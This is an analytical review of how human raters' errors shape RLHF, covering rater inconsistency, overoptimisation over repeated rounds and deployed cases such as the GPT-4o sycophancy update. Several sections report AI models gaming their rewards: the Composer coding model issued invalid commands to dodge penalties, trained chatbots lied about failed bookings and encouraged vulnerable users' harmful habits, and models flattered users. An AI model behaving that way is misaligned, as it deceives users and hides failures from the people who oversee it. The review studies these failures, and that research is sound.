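Open-ended writing is also difficult to evaluate. When people scored stories by GPT-3 models of different sizes, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recovered less than half of the preferences they expected. Their own method, which assesses whole systems, recovered the order of the models by size.

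### Labels without a settled preference

These experiments assume that raters have a preference for the screen to record. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and that they may form a view on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the same happens when people rate language models.

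Two public datasets include cases where one person scored very similar material more than once. PRISM contains scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, both on scales that go up to 100. The person's two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and reply were identical both times. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 (57%) as "non-attitudes", in which the rater had no preference to express. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified another 14 as preferences that raters constructed while answering. One rater gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced once and evasive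 the other time.

The 57% is a share of the 44 cases that the researchers had already selected for inconsistency, not of all labels. The 25 non-attitudes among those cases are less than 4% of the similar pairs in PRISM.

In PluriHarms, one rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and a score of 0 to a differently worded version. Among pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. More consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and leaving out the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. The scale may explain part of the link between consistency and higher scores, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little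 room to be inconsistent.

Random inconsistency mostly weakens the training signal. Sensitivity to wording is more relevant to rater exploitation, because a policy can learn which wording people reward. A forced choice may make this worse, since a rater with no view must still choose and may pick the response that sounds more confident.

The main study is less vulnerable to this problem because its questions had right answers and raters could choose "unsure". Ghafouri and colleagues also concede that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. They leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

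### Who wrote the prompt?

Chatbot Arena voters, most of them anonymous and untrained, judge replies to their own prompts. Wen and colleagues note that companies use these votes to train, evaluate and advertise models.

Writing the prompt can make a rater better or worse at judging the replies. A rater who asks a riddle already knows the answer and can check the replies against it. A rater who asks a question without knowing the answer may have to judge the replies by how they sound, and one who states an opinion may prefer the reply that agrees with it.

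Lambert, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, asks whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the replies. Giving the two jobs to different people might reduce the reward for flattery. But this is hard in a long conversation, where the next message depends on the reply just chosen. In Anthropic's early interface, the same worker talked to the model and chose between its replies.

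In Project Lily, contractors read conversations that other people had with ChatGPT, along with a "user memories summary", which can include the person's interests and location. According to Tom's Hardware, they check whether the reply answers the question and look for patronising language, emojis, flattery and overused "AI-speak". ChatGPT is allowed to say that it found information, but not that it knows something "as a chef". One reviewer said that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves.

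Contractors should find it easier to resist flattery meant for someone else, especially when their instructions warn against it. Cox reports that one of the project's aims is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. But a contractor may not know things that the user knows. For example, a user may notice at once that ChatGPT has given the wrong date for their school reunion, while a contractor may have no way to check it.

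Project Lily uses a seven-point scale, as did Bansal and colleagues, whose participants gave equal scores to 41% of pairs. Project Lily's contractors score several versions of a reply, so they may spread their scores more widely. A developer could turn these scores into comparisons by pairing the highest-scoring reply with a random lower-scoring one, a method Lambert describes. The binary record would then be the same whether a reply that scored 6 was paired with a 5 or a 2.

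The main study's raters had not written the questions and had no personal stake in the answers. In this respect they resembled Project Lily's contractors more than Chatbot Arena's voters. The study therefore does not capture the advantage some voters have of already knowing the answer, or the temptation to favor responses that agree with their own views.

### Test questions and everyday requests

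Laboratory studies use questions with known answers, but developers need human raters most for answers that can't be checked automatically. Wang and colleagues describe recent work that uses fixed rules to reward models in mathematics, logic and competitive programming, but still relies on human feedback for requests such as writing an engaging story.

Developers can now score programming problems like those in the main study by running tests, so raters' mistakes on such problems may affect production training less than the study suggests. Their mistakes on open-ended requests probably matter more. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their study left out open-ended questions and engineering work, but they expect similar results there because raters have the same weaknesses.

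HelpSteer3-Preference gives a rough idea of a broader mix of tasks. Its prompts come mostly from real conversations with chatbots. General requests make up 46%, code 22%, languages other than English 20%, and science and mathematics 12%. The earlier conversation and the two replies together average about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words of English. A passage in the main study averages about 3,750 words. The HelpSteer3 raters therefore usually had less to read, but they had no passage that contained the answer. The prompts date from April 2024 or earlier, so the mix may have changed since.

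An everyday reply can also be partly wrong. If a travel plan contains nine good suggestions and a museum that has closed, a rater has to decide how much that error matters. The main study's raters could only call an answer correct or incorrect. Wen and colleagues suggest testing whether more detailed feedback would be harder to exploit. Marking the false sentence would be one way to give such feedback.

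Asking raters for reasons may help, but it is not a reliable safeguard. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset, reports that raters' written reasons seldom mentioned style (5.9%) or features related to sycophancy (1.4%). The paper takes this as a sign that guidance to focus on substance worked. But raters may not know what influenced them. In the main study, the rater who accepted invented statistics about open-access publishing gave them as the reason, which looks like a judgement of substance.

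Specialist work often has requirements that a test question does not. An engineer who reviews a change to a company's software needs to know what the rest of the system does, because a change can pass a few tests and still be unsafe. Commercial specialists may have that knowledge, but the main study offers little evidence about how well they use it.

Long outputs from AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, resemble the laboratory tasks even less. If an agent makes 20 changes to a program, one of them faulty, a rater who inspects five at random will miss the fault 75% of the time, even if they judge those five perfectly. An agent that has learned to write reassuring reports might also persuade the rater to inspect fewer changes. For this kind of work, the main study probably understates how many errors raters miss, unless automatic tests catch them first.

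### Reweighting a false positive rate

If researchers had a false positive rate for each kind of task, they could combine the rates to match a particular developer's work. Suppose raters accept 60% of wrong answers on hard tasks and 15% on easy ones. If hard tasks supply a share $h$ of all the wrong answers, the overall false positive rate is

$$0.60h + 0.15(1-h)$$

This gives 42% when hard tasks supply 60% of the wrong answers and 19.5% when they supply 10%, with equally good raters in both cases. A study made up mostly of hard questions could therefore report more than twice the production rate.

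In the overall false positive rate, hard and easy tasks have to be weighted by their shares of the wrong answers, not of the prompts. If a model gets half of 100 hard prompts and 5% of 900 easy prompts wrong, the hard prompts account for 50 of the 95 wrong answers, although they are only a tenth of all prompts. The overall false positive rate is then about 39%.

Training can also change the mix of questions that the model gets wrong, so Wen and colleagues counted only those it got wrong both before and after training. If the model in this example learns to get all but five of the easy prompts right, the share of wrong answers that raters accept rises to about 56%, even though they accept fewer in total (about 31 instead of 37).

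To do the calculation for a real pipeline, someone would need to know:

- the mix of tasks in the judgements that the developer trains on, which may differ from the mix in users' conversations
- how often the model is wrong on each kind of task, before and after training
- how often the developer's own raters accept those wrong answers, using their usual screens
- how much weight each kind of judgement has in training, after the developer discards some and replaces others with automatic scores

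The developer should already know the first and last. To learn the other two, it would need experts to check a sample of answers. Outsiders can find the task mix for open datasets such as HelpSteer3-Preference, but they don't have the error rates.

By a rough calculation, training would raise the overall false positive rate on HelpSteer3-Preference by about 4 points if it affected only code, and by about 23 points if it also affected every other task as much as the reading task. This assumes that wrong answers follow the same mix of tasks as the prompts, and that training raises the rate for code by 18 points, as in the main study.

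## What changes over repeated rounds of training?

Wen and colleagues trained each model in a single run against a fixed reward. No rater saw the trained model's answers until the run was over, so nobody could penalize a bad behaviour while the policy was learning it. Commercial developers usually collect judgements of the latest model's answers, refit the reward model, train the policy again and repeat. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production RLHF as "rarely a single pass".

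Collecting new labels each round lets raters reject a trick the model has learned, but only if they notice it. If they approve a wrong answer, their labels train the next reward model to score such answers highly.

### Weekly labels in 2022 and 2023

Bai and colleagues collected Anthropic's helpfulness data in three stages. Raters first made 44,000 comparisons of replies from a model that had not yet been through RLHF. They then made 52,000 comparisons of replies that a reward model had picked as the best, usually from 16 candidates. Over the last five weeks or so, Anthropic trained new policies roughly weekly and had raters compare their replies, which added 22,000 comparisons.

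These last comparisons are on-policy data. In reinforcement learning, the term covers only data from the latest version of the policy, but Lambert notes that people who collect preferences also use it for replies from the current family of models.

Anthropic wanted such data because a reward model is least reliable on the replies that training favours. It learns mostly from ordinary replies, but the policy then moves towards replies that score higher than nearly all of them. To measure the problem, Bai and colleagues split their data in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one and scored its replies with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores because the policy had started to exploit that model's quirks. Both halves came from the same pool of raters, so this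 test could not reveal a mistake that the raters shared.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the newer data was better or just more plentiful. They trained two policies on datasets of equal size, one entirely from the first stage and the other drawn evenly from all three. Raters clearly preferred the second policy. That is good evidence that fresh labels raise human approval, but the raters had no answer key, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the remaining errors became harder to spot.

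Later comparisons were also harder to predict. The final reward model matched raters' choices 74% of the time on first-stage replies, 70% on second-stage replies and 67% on the newest. Bai and colleagues conclude that good replies are harder to tell apart. If so, tone and layout may decide more of the choices in later rounds, although lower accuracy alone does not show this.

Meta trained five successive versions of its chat model, RLHF-V1 to V5, as weekly batches of labels came in. *Llama 2* reports that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly unless it is trained on the newest model's answers. V3, which was trained only on samples from V2, got worse at writing rhyming poems, and Meta fixed this by bringing back the best samples from all earlier versions.

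Meta also looked for overoptimisation by scoring its models with a second reward model, trained on a range of public datasets. The two reward models' scores did not diverge, and Meta suggests that the repeated updates may have helped. But the public datasets also consisted largely of human preferences. If people in general favour confident answers, both reward models could give high scores to misplaced confidence and still agree.

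### Fifteen versions of a chat model

Few developers have described a more recent cycle in detail, but Meta has done so for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind them, developed between January 2024 and April 2025. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences, and Meta refitted its reward models as each new batch arrived.

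The table shows how quickly a reward model can go out of date. It gives the model's accuracy on comparisons from a batch dated late December 2024, where guessing would score 50%.

| How annotators made the comparisons | Reward model with data to mid-November | Reward model with the December batch added |
|---|---|---|
| Read a finished conversation | 61.9% | 74.2% |
| Chatted with the model themselves | 54.6% | 66.9% |

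After about six weeks, the older reward model performed only slightly better than chance on live chats. Changes in the model may not fully explain this, since the batches may also have differed in topics and tastes.

In another test, Nie and colleagues trained two policies from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. Among people who used the characters at all, use was 10.6% higher with the policy trained on the newer prompts. This supports keeping training close to current use, though the result concerns prompts, not labels.

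With the twelfth version, use fell by 2.9% among active users. In 70.7% of comparisons, a reward model fitted to user conversations scored its replies higher than the previous version's, above the usual 50–65%. A second reward model, fitted to internal conversations, scored them higher in only 43.7%. The new version also used far more emojis. Meta changed its annotation guidelines and data, and in later versions emoji use fell and engagement rose again. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

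Repeated rounds worked well here because the fault was easy to detect. A program can count emojis, and Meta routinely compares emoji use, length, formatting and stock phrases in preferred and rejected replies. Meta has no similar way to count plausible false statements. The annotators also ranked replies by how engaging they were, so a false claim about history might remain after every round if it made the conversation more engaging.

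### How overoptimisation works

The twelfth version is an example of overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found a formula that describes this effect. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far training had moved a policy from the starting model. To calculate it, the probability that the trained policy gives an answer is divided by the probability that the starting model gives the same answer. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over the answers the trained policy writes. It is zero if training has changed nothing.

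If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward after reinforcement learning is roughly

$$R = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $a$ reflects how much the policy gains at first from following the reward model, and $b$ reflects how quickly the reward model becomes unreliable. Both depend on the experiment. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the policy could train for longer before quality fell.

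Take $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$ as an illustration. The true reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero:

$$a - b - b \log d = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad d = e^{a/b - 1} = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$$

The policy's gain falls back to zero where $\log d = a/b$, which gives $d = e^{2.5} \approx 12.2$. The reward model's scores for the policy may still be rising at that point.

Gao and colleagues also used the formula to estimate the benefit of fresh labels. Suppose a developer covers the same total distance in $k$ equal rounds and refits the reward model before each. If every round follows the same curve from its own starting point, the total reward is

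$$R = k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k)$$

| Total distance $d$ | True reward, one run | True reward, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| 12.2 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 16 | −1.7 | 5.3 |

At best, three rounds triple both the distance at which reward peaks and the height of the peak. Gao and colleagues assumed that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together. They expected the result to fail if the rounds became too short.

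"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with six billion parameters as the "true" reward, to avoid paying for human labels. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller reward models were fitted to 90,000 of them. The paper's formula therefore describes how a policy exploits an imperfect copy of a model, not how it exploits people.

Gao and colleagues say that their experiment leaves out another source of overoptimisation, in which raters choose behaviour that only appears to be what they want. They give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Even a reward model that reproduced those raters' judgements perfectly would have rewarded this behaviour.

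Later work has the same limitation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the formula to methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, but it measures true quality by how often GPT-4 prefers the result. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) criticises earlier research for taking the imperfect reward model as given, without asking how far a policy can safely be optimised with the preference data behind that model. The question is reasonable for a developer deciding when to buy more labels, but the answer also depends on whether the labels are right.

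### Four simulated rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran repeated rounds of training in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, whereas Gao and colleagues only calculated what such rounds would do. In each of four rounds, a policy of 410 million parameters answered 1,000 instructions, and a model of seven billion parameters labelled pairs of answers in place of human raters. Wolf and colleagues then fitted a new reward model of 70 or 160 million parameters and trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They repeated most versions of the experiment eight times with different random seeds.

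Overoptimisation decreased from round to round. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 (a $d$ of about 14). By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained with every method tested.

Two choices mattered most:

- **Labels.** Fitting each reward model to the labels from all rounds so far worked better than using only the latest, or a sample of constant size.
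- **Starting point.** Restarting the policy from its original version each round was the most reliable choice. A policy that carried on from its previous version could not recover after overoptimising again in the second round, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth.

In 2022, Anthropic mixed new comparisons with old ones and trained a new policy for each round. Meta also restarted from the base model for each version of Llama 2.

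These results are encouraging about quirks of the reward model, but they are much weaker evidence about raters' mistakes, because the simulated rater was right by definition. Each new batch of its labels therefore brought the reward model closer to the truth. Labels from human raters bring the reward model closer to what the raters approve, including the errors they miss. Keeping all the old labels then also has a drawback, because it preserves every mistaken approval from earlier rounds.

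### Visible and hidden flaws

Suppose a model gives 100 flawed answers to a fixed set of questions. Fifty have visible flaws, such as a sum that doesn't add up, and raters miss 10% of those. The other fifty have hidden flaws, such as an invented but plausible source, and raters miss 80% of those, so they accept 45 of the 100 answers in total.

The developer now runs three rounds of training. Each round corrects half of the remaining answers with visible flaws and leaves the answers with hidden flaws unchanged.

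| | Visible flaws | Hidden flaws | All flawed answers | Flawed answers accepted | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| After round 1 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 42.5 | 57% |
| After round 2 | 12.5 | 50 | 62.5 | 41.3 | 66% |
| After round 3 | 6.3 | 50 | 56.3 | 40.6 | 72% |

The false positive rate has risen by 27 percentage points, more than in the main study, although the model has not learned to mislead anyone. Answers with hidden flaws are exactly as convincing as before, but they make up a larger share of the remaining errors because the easily caught ones are gone. Users are better off because the model makes fewer errors and fewer get past a check, but they are less likely to catch the errors that do reach them.

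Now suppose training corrects only half of the visible flaws it removes and turns the rest into hidden ones. After three rounds, there are about 6 visible flaws and 72 hidden ones. The false positive rate is 74%, almost the same as in the harmless case, but the number of flawed answers that raters accept has risen from 45 to about 58. In the harmless case, it fell to 41.

Wen and colleagues' control distinguishes the two cases by counting only questions that the model got wrong both times. In the harmless case, the 56 answers that remain wrong have the same flaws as before, so the rate is 72% both times. In the harmful case, 78 answers remain wrong, and the rate rises from 55% to 74% because about 22 of them now have a hidden flaw instead of a visible one.

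Even this control leaves one case unclear. An answer can have both a flaw that raters usually catch and one that they usually miss, and training may remove only the first. If raters catch the two independently, they accept the original answer 8% of the time (10% of 80%) and the partly repaired one 80% of the time. The repaired answer is still wrong, so it counts in the comparison, and its approval is higher because raters often miss the remaining flaw. Yet the model has fixed one flaw and added nothing deceptive. This may describe some of the programs in the main study, where Wen and colleagues found fewer of the common errors that people check for. It is less serious than a model inventing evidence, although a user who runs the program is no better off.

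### What fresh labels reward

Whether training leads a model to correct its flaws or hide them depends partly on how much each raises approval. Suppose raters approve 90% of right answers, 80% of answers with a hidden flaw and 10% of answers with a visible flaw. Correcting a visible flaw then raises approval by 80 percentage points, while hiding it raises approval by 70. Correcting a hidden flaw adds only 10. When the right answer is hard to find, hiding the flaw may be a much easier way to raise the score.

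Another round of labels from the same raters does not by itself change these incentives. It can strengthen them if the new reward model predicts more accurately which flaws raters miss. The incentives change if raters learn to spot the hidden flaw, or if the developer notices it and revises the guidelines, as Meta did with emojis.

The main study's figures suggest that a second round of training might have given little or no reward for being right. After training with the reward model built from untimed judgements, raters misjudged 58.5% of answers and accepted about 65% of wrong ones. If half the answers were right, raters must have accepted only about 48% of the right ones. A reward model fitted to those verdicts would, on average, have scored wrong answers above right ones. In the Chatbot Arena version, the same calculation gives acceptance rates of 70% for wrong answers and 74% for right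 ones, so the verdicts would have favoured right answers only slightly. A new reward model without access to the stories would have had only the raters' verdicts to tell right answers from wrong ones.

This result is calculated, and nobody has run that second round. Production raters with more time or expertise might reject enough wrong answers to correct the policy. No published study appears to have trained a model over several rounds with human raters and checked the raters' judgments against known answers in each round.

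Training once against a fixed reward probably overstates how long a policy can keep a behavior that raters would immediately reject. This matters less for the main study's false positive rate, which counts only errors that people accepted. For errors that raters keep accepting, one round of training may understate what several rounds would produce.

### Automatic checks and AI judges

Some of the reward in production doesn't come from people. In mathematics, a developer can mark a correct answer as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected without asking anyone. Lambert gives another example, a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g". The developer prompts a model with and without the "g" rule, and marks the poem that follows the rule as chosen.

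An accurate check can make a large difference because it penalises hidden flaws as much as visible ones. Suppose the reward combines raters' approval, at the rates used above, with a check that scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 0.

| Weight on the automatic check | Gain from hiding a visible flaw | Gain from correcting a hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
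| 50% | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Giving an automatic check a weight of only 20% nearly triples the reward for correcting a hidden flaw, but only in the answers it checks. If a developer checks mathematics automatically and relies on raters for medical advice, the reward for correcting a hidden flaw in the advice stays at 0.10. Better mathematical training might make the model more careful in general, but the reward for advice would not require it.

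A poorly designed check can also miss errors. In the main study, wrong programs could pass the two simple tests. The human error then comes from whoever wrote or chose the tests, rather than from a rater judging each answer.

An AI judge can make far more comparisons than people could. A developer may fit the judge to human preferences or give a general model written criteria. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that such feedback may inherit the judge's biases, which can include those it learned from people. The judge will also have weaknesses of its own, and a policy that exploits them may produce answers that people immediately reject.

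Some methods need no human labels. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) has one model repeatedly improve an answer and judge each new version against the last. In the training loop that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses, the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the model itself gives it. Suppose a user asks whether Reno or Los Angeles is further west, and the model answers "Los Angeles" 70% of the time and "Reno" 30% of the time. The wrong answer, Los Angeles, gets a reward of −0.36 and the right one, Reno, gets −1.20, so training makes the wrong answer even more likely. A user may believe it, but this isn't rater exploitation, because no rater has made a mistake.

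These papers show that training without human labels is possible, but they don't show how much commercial developers rely on it. Lambert expects AI feedback to supply a growing share of preference data, and says that developers now also have people write prompts and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. He considers the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models unknown. Meta's chat characters are one documented case from 2024 and 2025 in which people's preferences were still the main reward. However, engaging conversation is unusually hard to check automatically, so other products may depend on people much less.

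Even if a developer published the percentage of labels that came from people, outsiders would also need to know what the AI judges learned from to estimate the effect on rater exploitation. Suppose people make 50,000 comparisons, an AI judge fitted to them makes another 950,000, and the developer trains on all of them. People supplied only 5% of the labels, but the other 95% reproduce their preferences, and probably many of their mistakes. If the AI judge had learned from expert-checked answers instead, raters' errors could affect training much less, even though people still supplied 5% of the labels.

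## Do deployed systems show the same exploitation?

The best-documented failure of human feedback in a commercial chatbot involved flattery and ordinary users, not hidden errors and contract raters. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. The company began withdrawing it four days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

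### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company published a fuller explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with fresher data and changes to how the model used memories of a user. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

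To see how that can happen, imagine a user who shares a business plan with a serious flaw. The primary signal scores a candid reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while user ratings score them at 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings supply a share $w$ of the total reward, the candid reply leads by

$$0.3(1-w) - 0.5w = 0.3 - 0.8w$$

With a share of 35%, the candid reply still leads by 0.02. If memory also lets the model tailor its praise, so that users rate the flattering reply at 1.0 instead of 0.9, the flattering reply leads by 0.015. Neither change alone would have reversed the order.

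Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some of the experts who try out each new model said the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable test results and released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

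The user trial was a poor check for flattery. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to training. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will score well in both training and the trial.

OpenAI gives no figure for how much sycophancy rose, and it does not report training the same model without the user ratings. The ratings probably contributed, but outsiders can't tell how much.

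### Users and contract raters

Unlike most contractors, ChatGPT users rate replies to their own questions, and nobody trains them to look for flattery or checks their ratings.

A user who gives flattery a thumbs-up may be accurately reporting that the reply was pleasant to read. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o case do not separate such ratings from those of users who were fooled, so the case is weak evidence about contract raters. If trained raters' judgements supplied much of the primary signal, the case would suggest that they had helped restrain sycophancy, but OpenAI does not disclose what that signal consisted of.

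*From Preference Data to Personalization* lets us roughly compare Chatbot Arena's voters with the paid crowdworkers behind Anthropic's public data. For each group, the table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Comparisons | Arena voters | Anthropic's crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| All with a claim by the user | +8.6 points | +10.6 points |
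| Low stakes | +7.8 points | +12.5 points |
| High stakes | +16.3 points | +2.9 points |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 points | +3.4 points |

The crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more overall, but much less where agreeing could do harm. This fits the idea that people are worse at resisting flattery in their own conversations. But the two groups judged different prompts and different models' replies, and an AI grader decided how agreeable each reply was. Instructions and recruitment may also matter. In a third dataset, whose paid annotators came from five countries, the overall preference for agreement was only +1.5 points.

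Users also seem to approve of some conversations that could harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a delusion. Users gave conversations with these signs a thumbs-up more often than usual. This correlation does not show that Anthropic's training on human feedback caused the behaviour.

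### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Experimenters can't ethically train a chatbot on the approval of vulnerable people to see what happens. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated users instead. (Carroll later helped to re-examine the main study's training code.)

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and placed it in four kinds of conversation:

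- **Therapy.** A user wants support for a harmful habit, such as drug use.
- **Booking.** A user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool fails where the user can't see it.
- **Advice.** A user is unsure whether to try something harmful.
- **Politics.** A user asks a question that reveals a strong political opinion.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 128,000 opening situations. Other language models played the users and supplied their ratings. After each batch, Williams and colleagues trained the model to produce more responses like those rated thumbs-up and fewer like those rated thumbs-down, then collected ratings of the new version. They stopped when the ratings no longer improved.

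Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use and theft and agreed with extreme political views. When a booking failed, it claimed the booking had succeeded or sometimes tried to talk the user out of the trip.

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. Williams and colleagues then reran the therapy conversations with a mixture of users, most of whom preferred honest advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their habits while treating everyone else properly.

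The incentive appears in a hypothetical case where ordinary users approve 70% of honest advice and 10% of harmful encouragement, while vulnerable users approve 20% of honest advice and 90% of harmful encouragement.

| The model's behaviour | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 69.0% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Encouragement only for the vulnerable 2% | 70.4% |

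Targeting vulnerable users raises a model's average approval by only 1.4 points, but it doesn't lower approval from anyone else. A model that couldn't identify who would rate its answer would get the most approval by giving everyone honest advice. When the raters are contractors, the model usually has no information about them. Williams and colleagues point out that this protection weakens if raters talk to the model themselves, as Anthropic's did in 2022.

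The obvious remedies had mixed results. Adding safety data did little to stop the harmful advice in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task it stopped the lies and left the model steering users away from booking, which is harder to notice. Existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently on those tests from the original.

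The simulated users are the main weakness of these experiments. Williams and colleagues designed the feedback to be exploitable, and they concede that the setup for advice conversations was unrealistic. The results are good evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to find and exploit such users if they exist, but don't show how many real people would rate a chatbot this way.

### A coding assistant trained on its users

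*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training on real users at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Cursor releases a version of its coding model Composer, turns users' responses into rewards, trains the model and tests the result. The cycle takes about five hours. In one trial, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages.

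Composer also learned two ways to exploit its reward. Cursor discarded any example with an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a bad score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward.

Both are failures of the training reward, and neither required a user to mistake bad work for good. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a simulated test, because they are trying to get something done. Their argument is convincing for code that visibly fails. But if a user accepts an edit with a hidden security flaw, the edit stays in the program and looks like a success until someone finds the flaw.

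### Tuning for Chatbot Arena

Developers have a commercial reason to please Chatbot Arena voters, since a high rank is good publicity. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied two million Arena comparisons and found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

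Choosing among versions of a model by votes selects for whatever wins votes, even if no one trains the model on them. The best of 27 scores is typically about two standard deviations above the average. If half of the variation in scores came from how answers sounded, on average half of the winner's lead over the average would too. Some of the lead may also be luck. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

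They also trained three versions of a seven-billion-parameter model on different amounts of Arena data.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on Arena-style prompts | Score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test stayed about the same. This resembles the main study's pattern of approval rising without correctness, except that GPT-4o picked the winners, so no person was fooled. The models may have become better at the kinds of request that Arena users make, which the knowledge test would not detect. Some of those requests also recur, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the next month. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can improve a model's standing on Arena, but not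 that it makes the model's errors more convincing.

### Did human feedback cause the sycophancy?

Finding sycophancy in a released model does not show where in training the model learned it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models (OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3) after each stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on each model, for nine comparisons in all.

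Before preference training, when the models had learned to imitate example answers, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One of the largest increases came after preference training, during a further stage that used automatically checkable rewards. On a test of agreement with users' opinions, OLMo 3 went from 79.6% to 81.8% during preference training, then to 93.5% after the further stage.

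This undermines the common assumption that sycophancy in a commercial model must come from its raters. It is weaker evidence about how much commercial raters contribute, because all three models learned directly from fixed sets of comparisons, without the repeated rounds of fresh labels that some companies use. If Lambert is right that no open model has fully open human preference data, much of their preference data may also have come from AI judges.

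The choice of test also matters. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that counting how often a model changes its answer mixes up how strongly a user's claim pulls on the model with how firmly the model held its original answer. Later training mostly changes how firmly the model holds its answer.

A model's sycophancy can also depend on the text it is given during a conversation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. No one had retrained the models, so human feedback can't have caused this increase directly, though earlier training may have made them responsive to profiles.

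### Other safeguards

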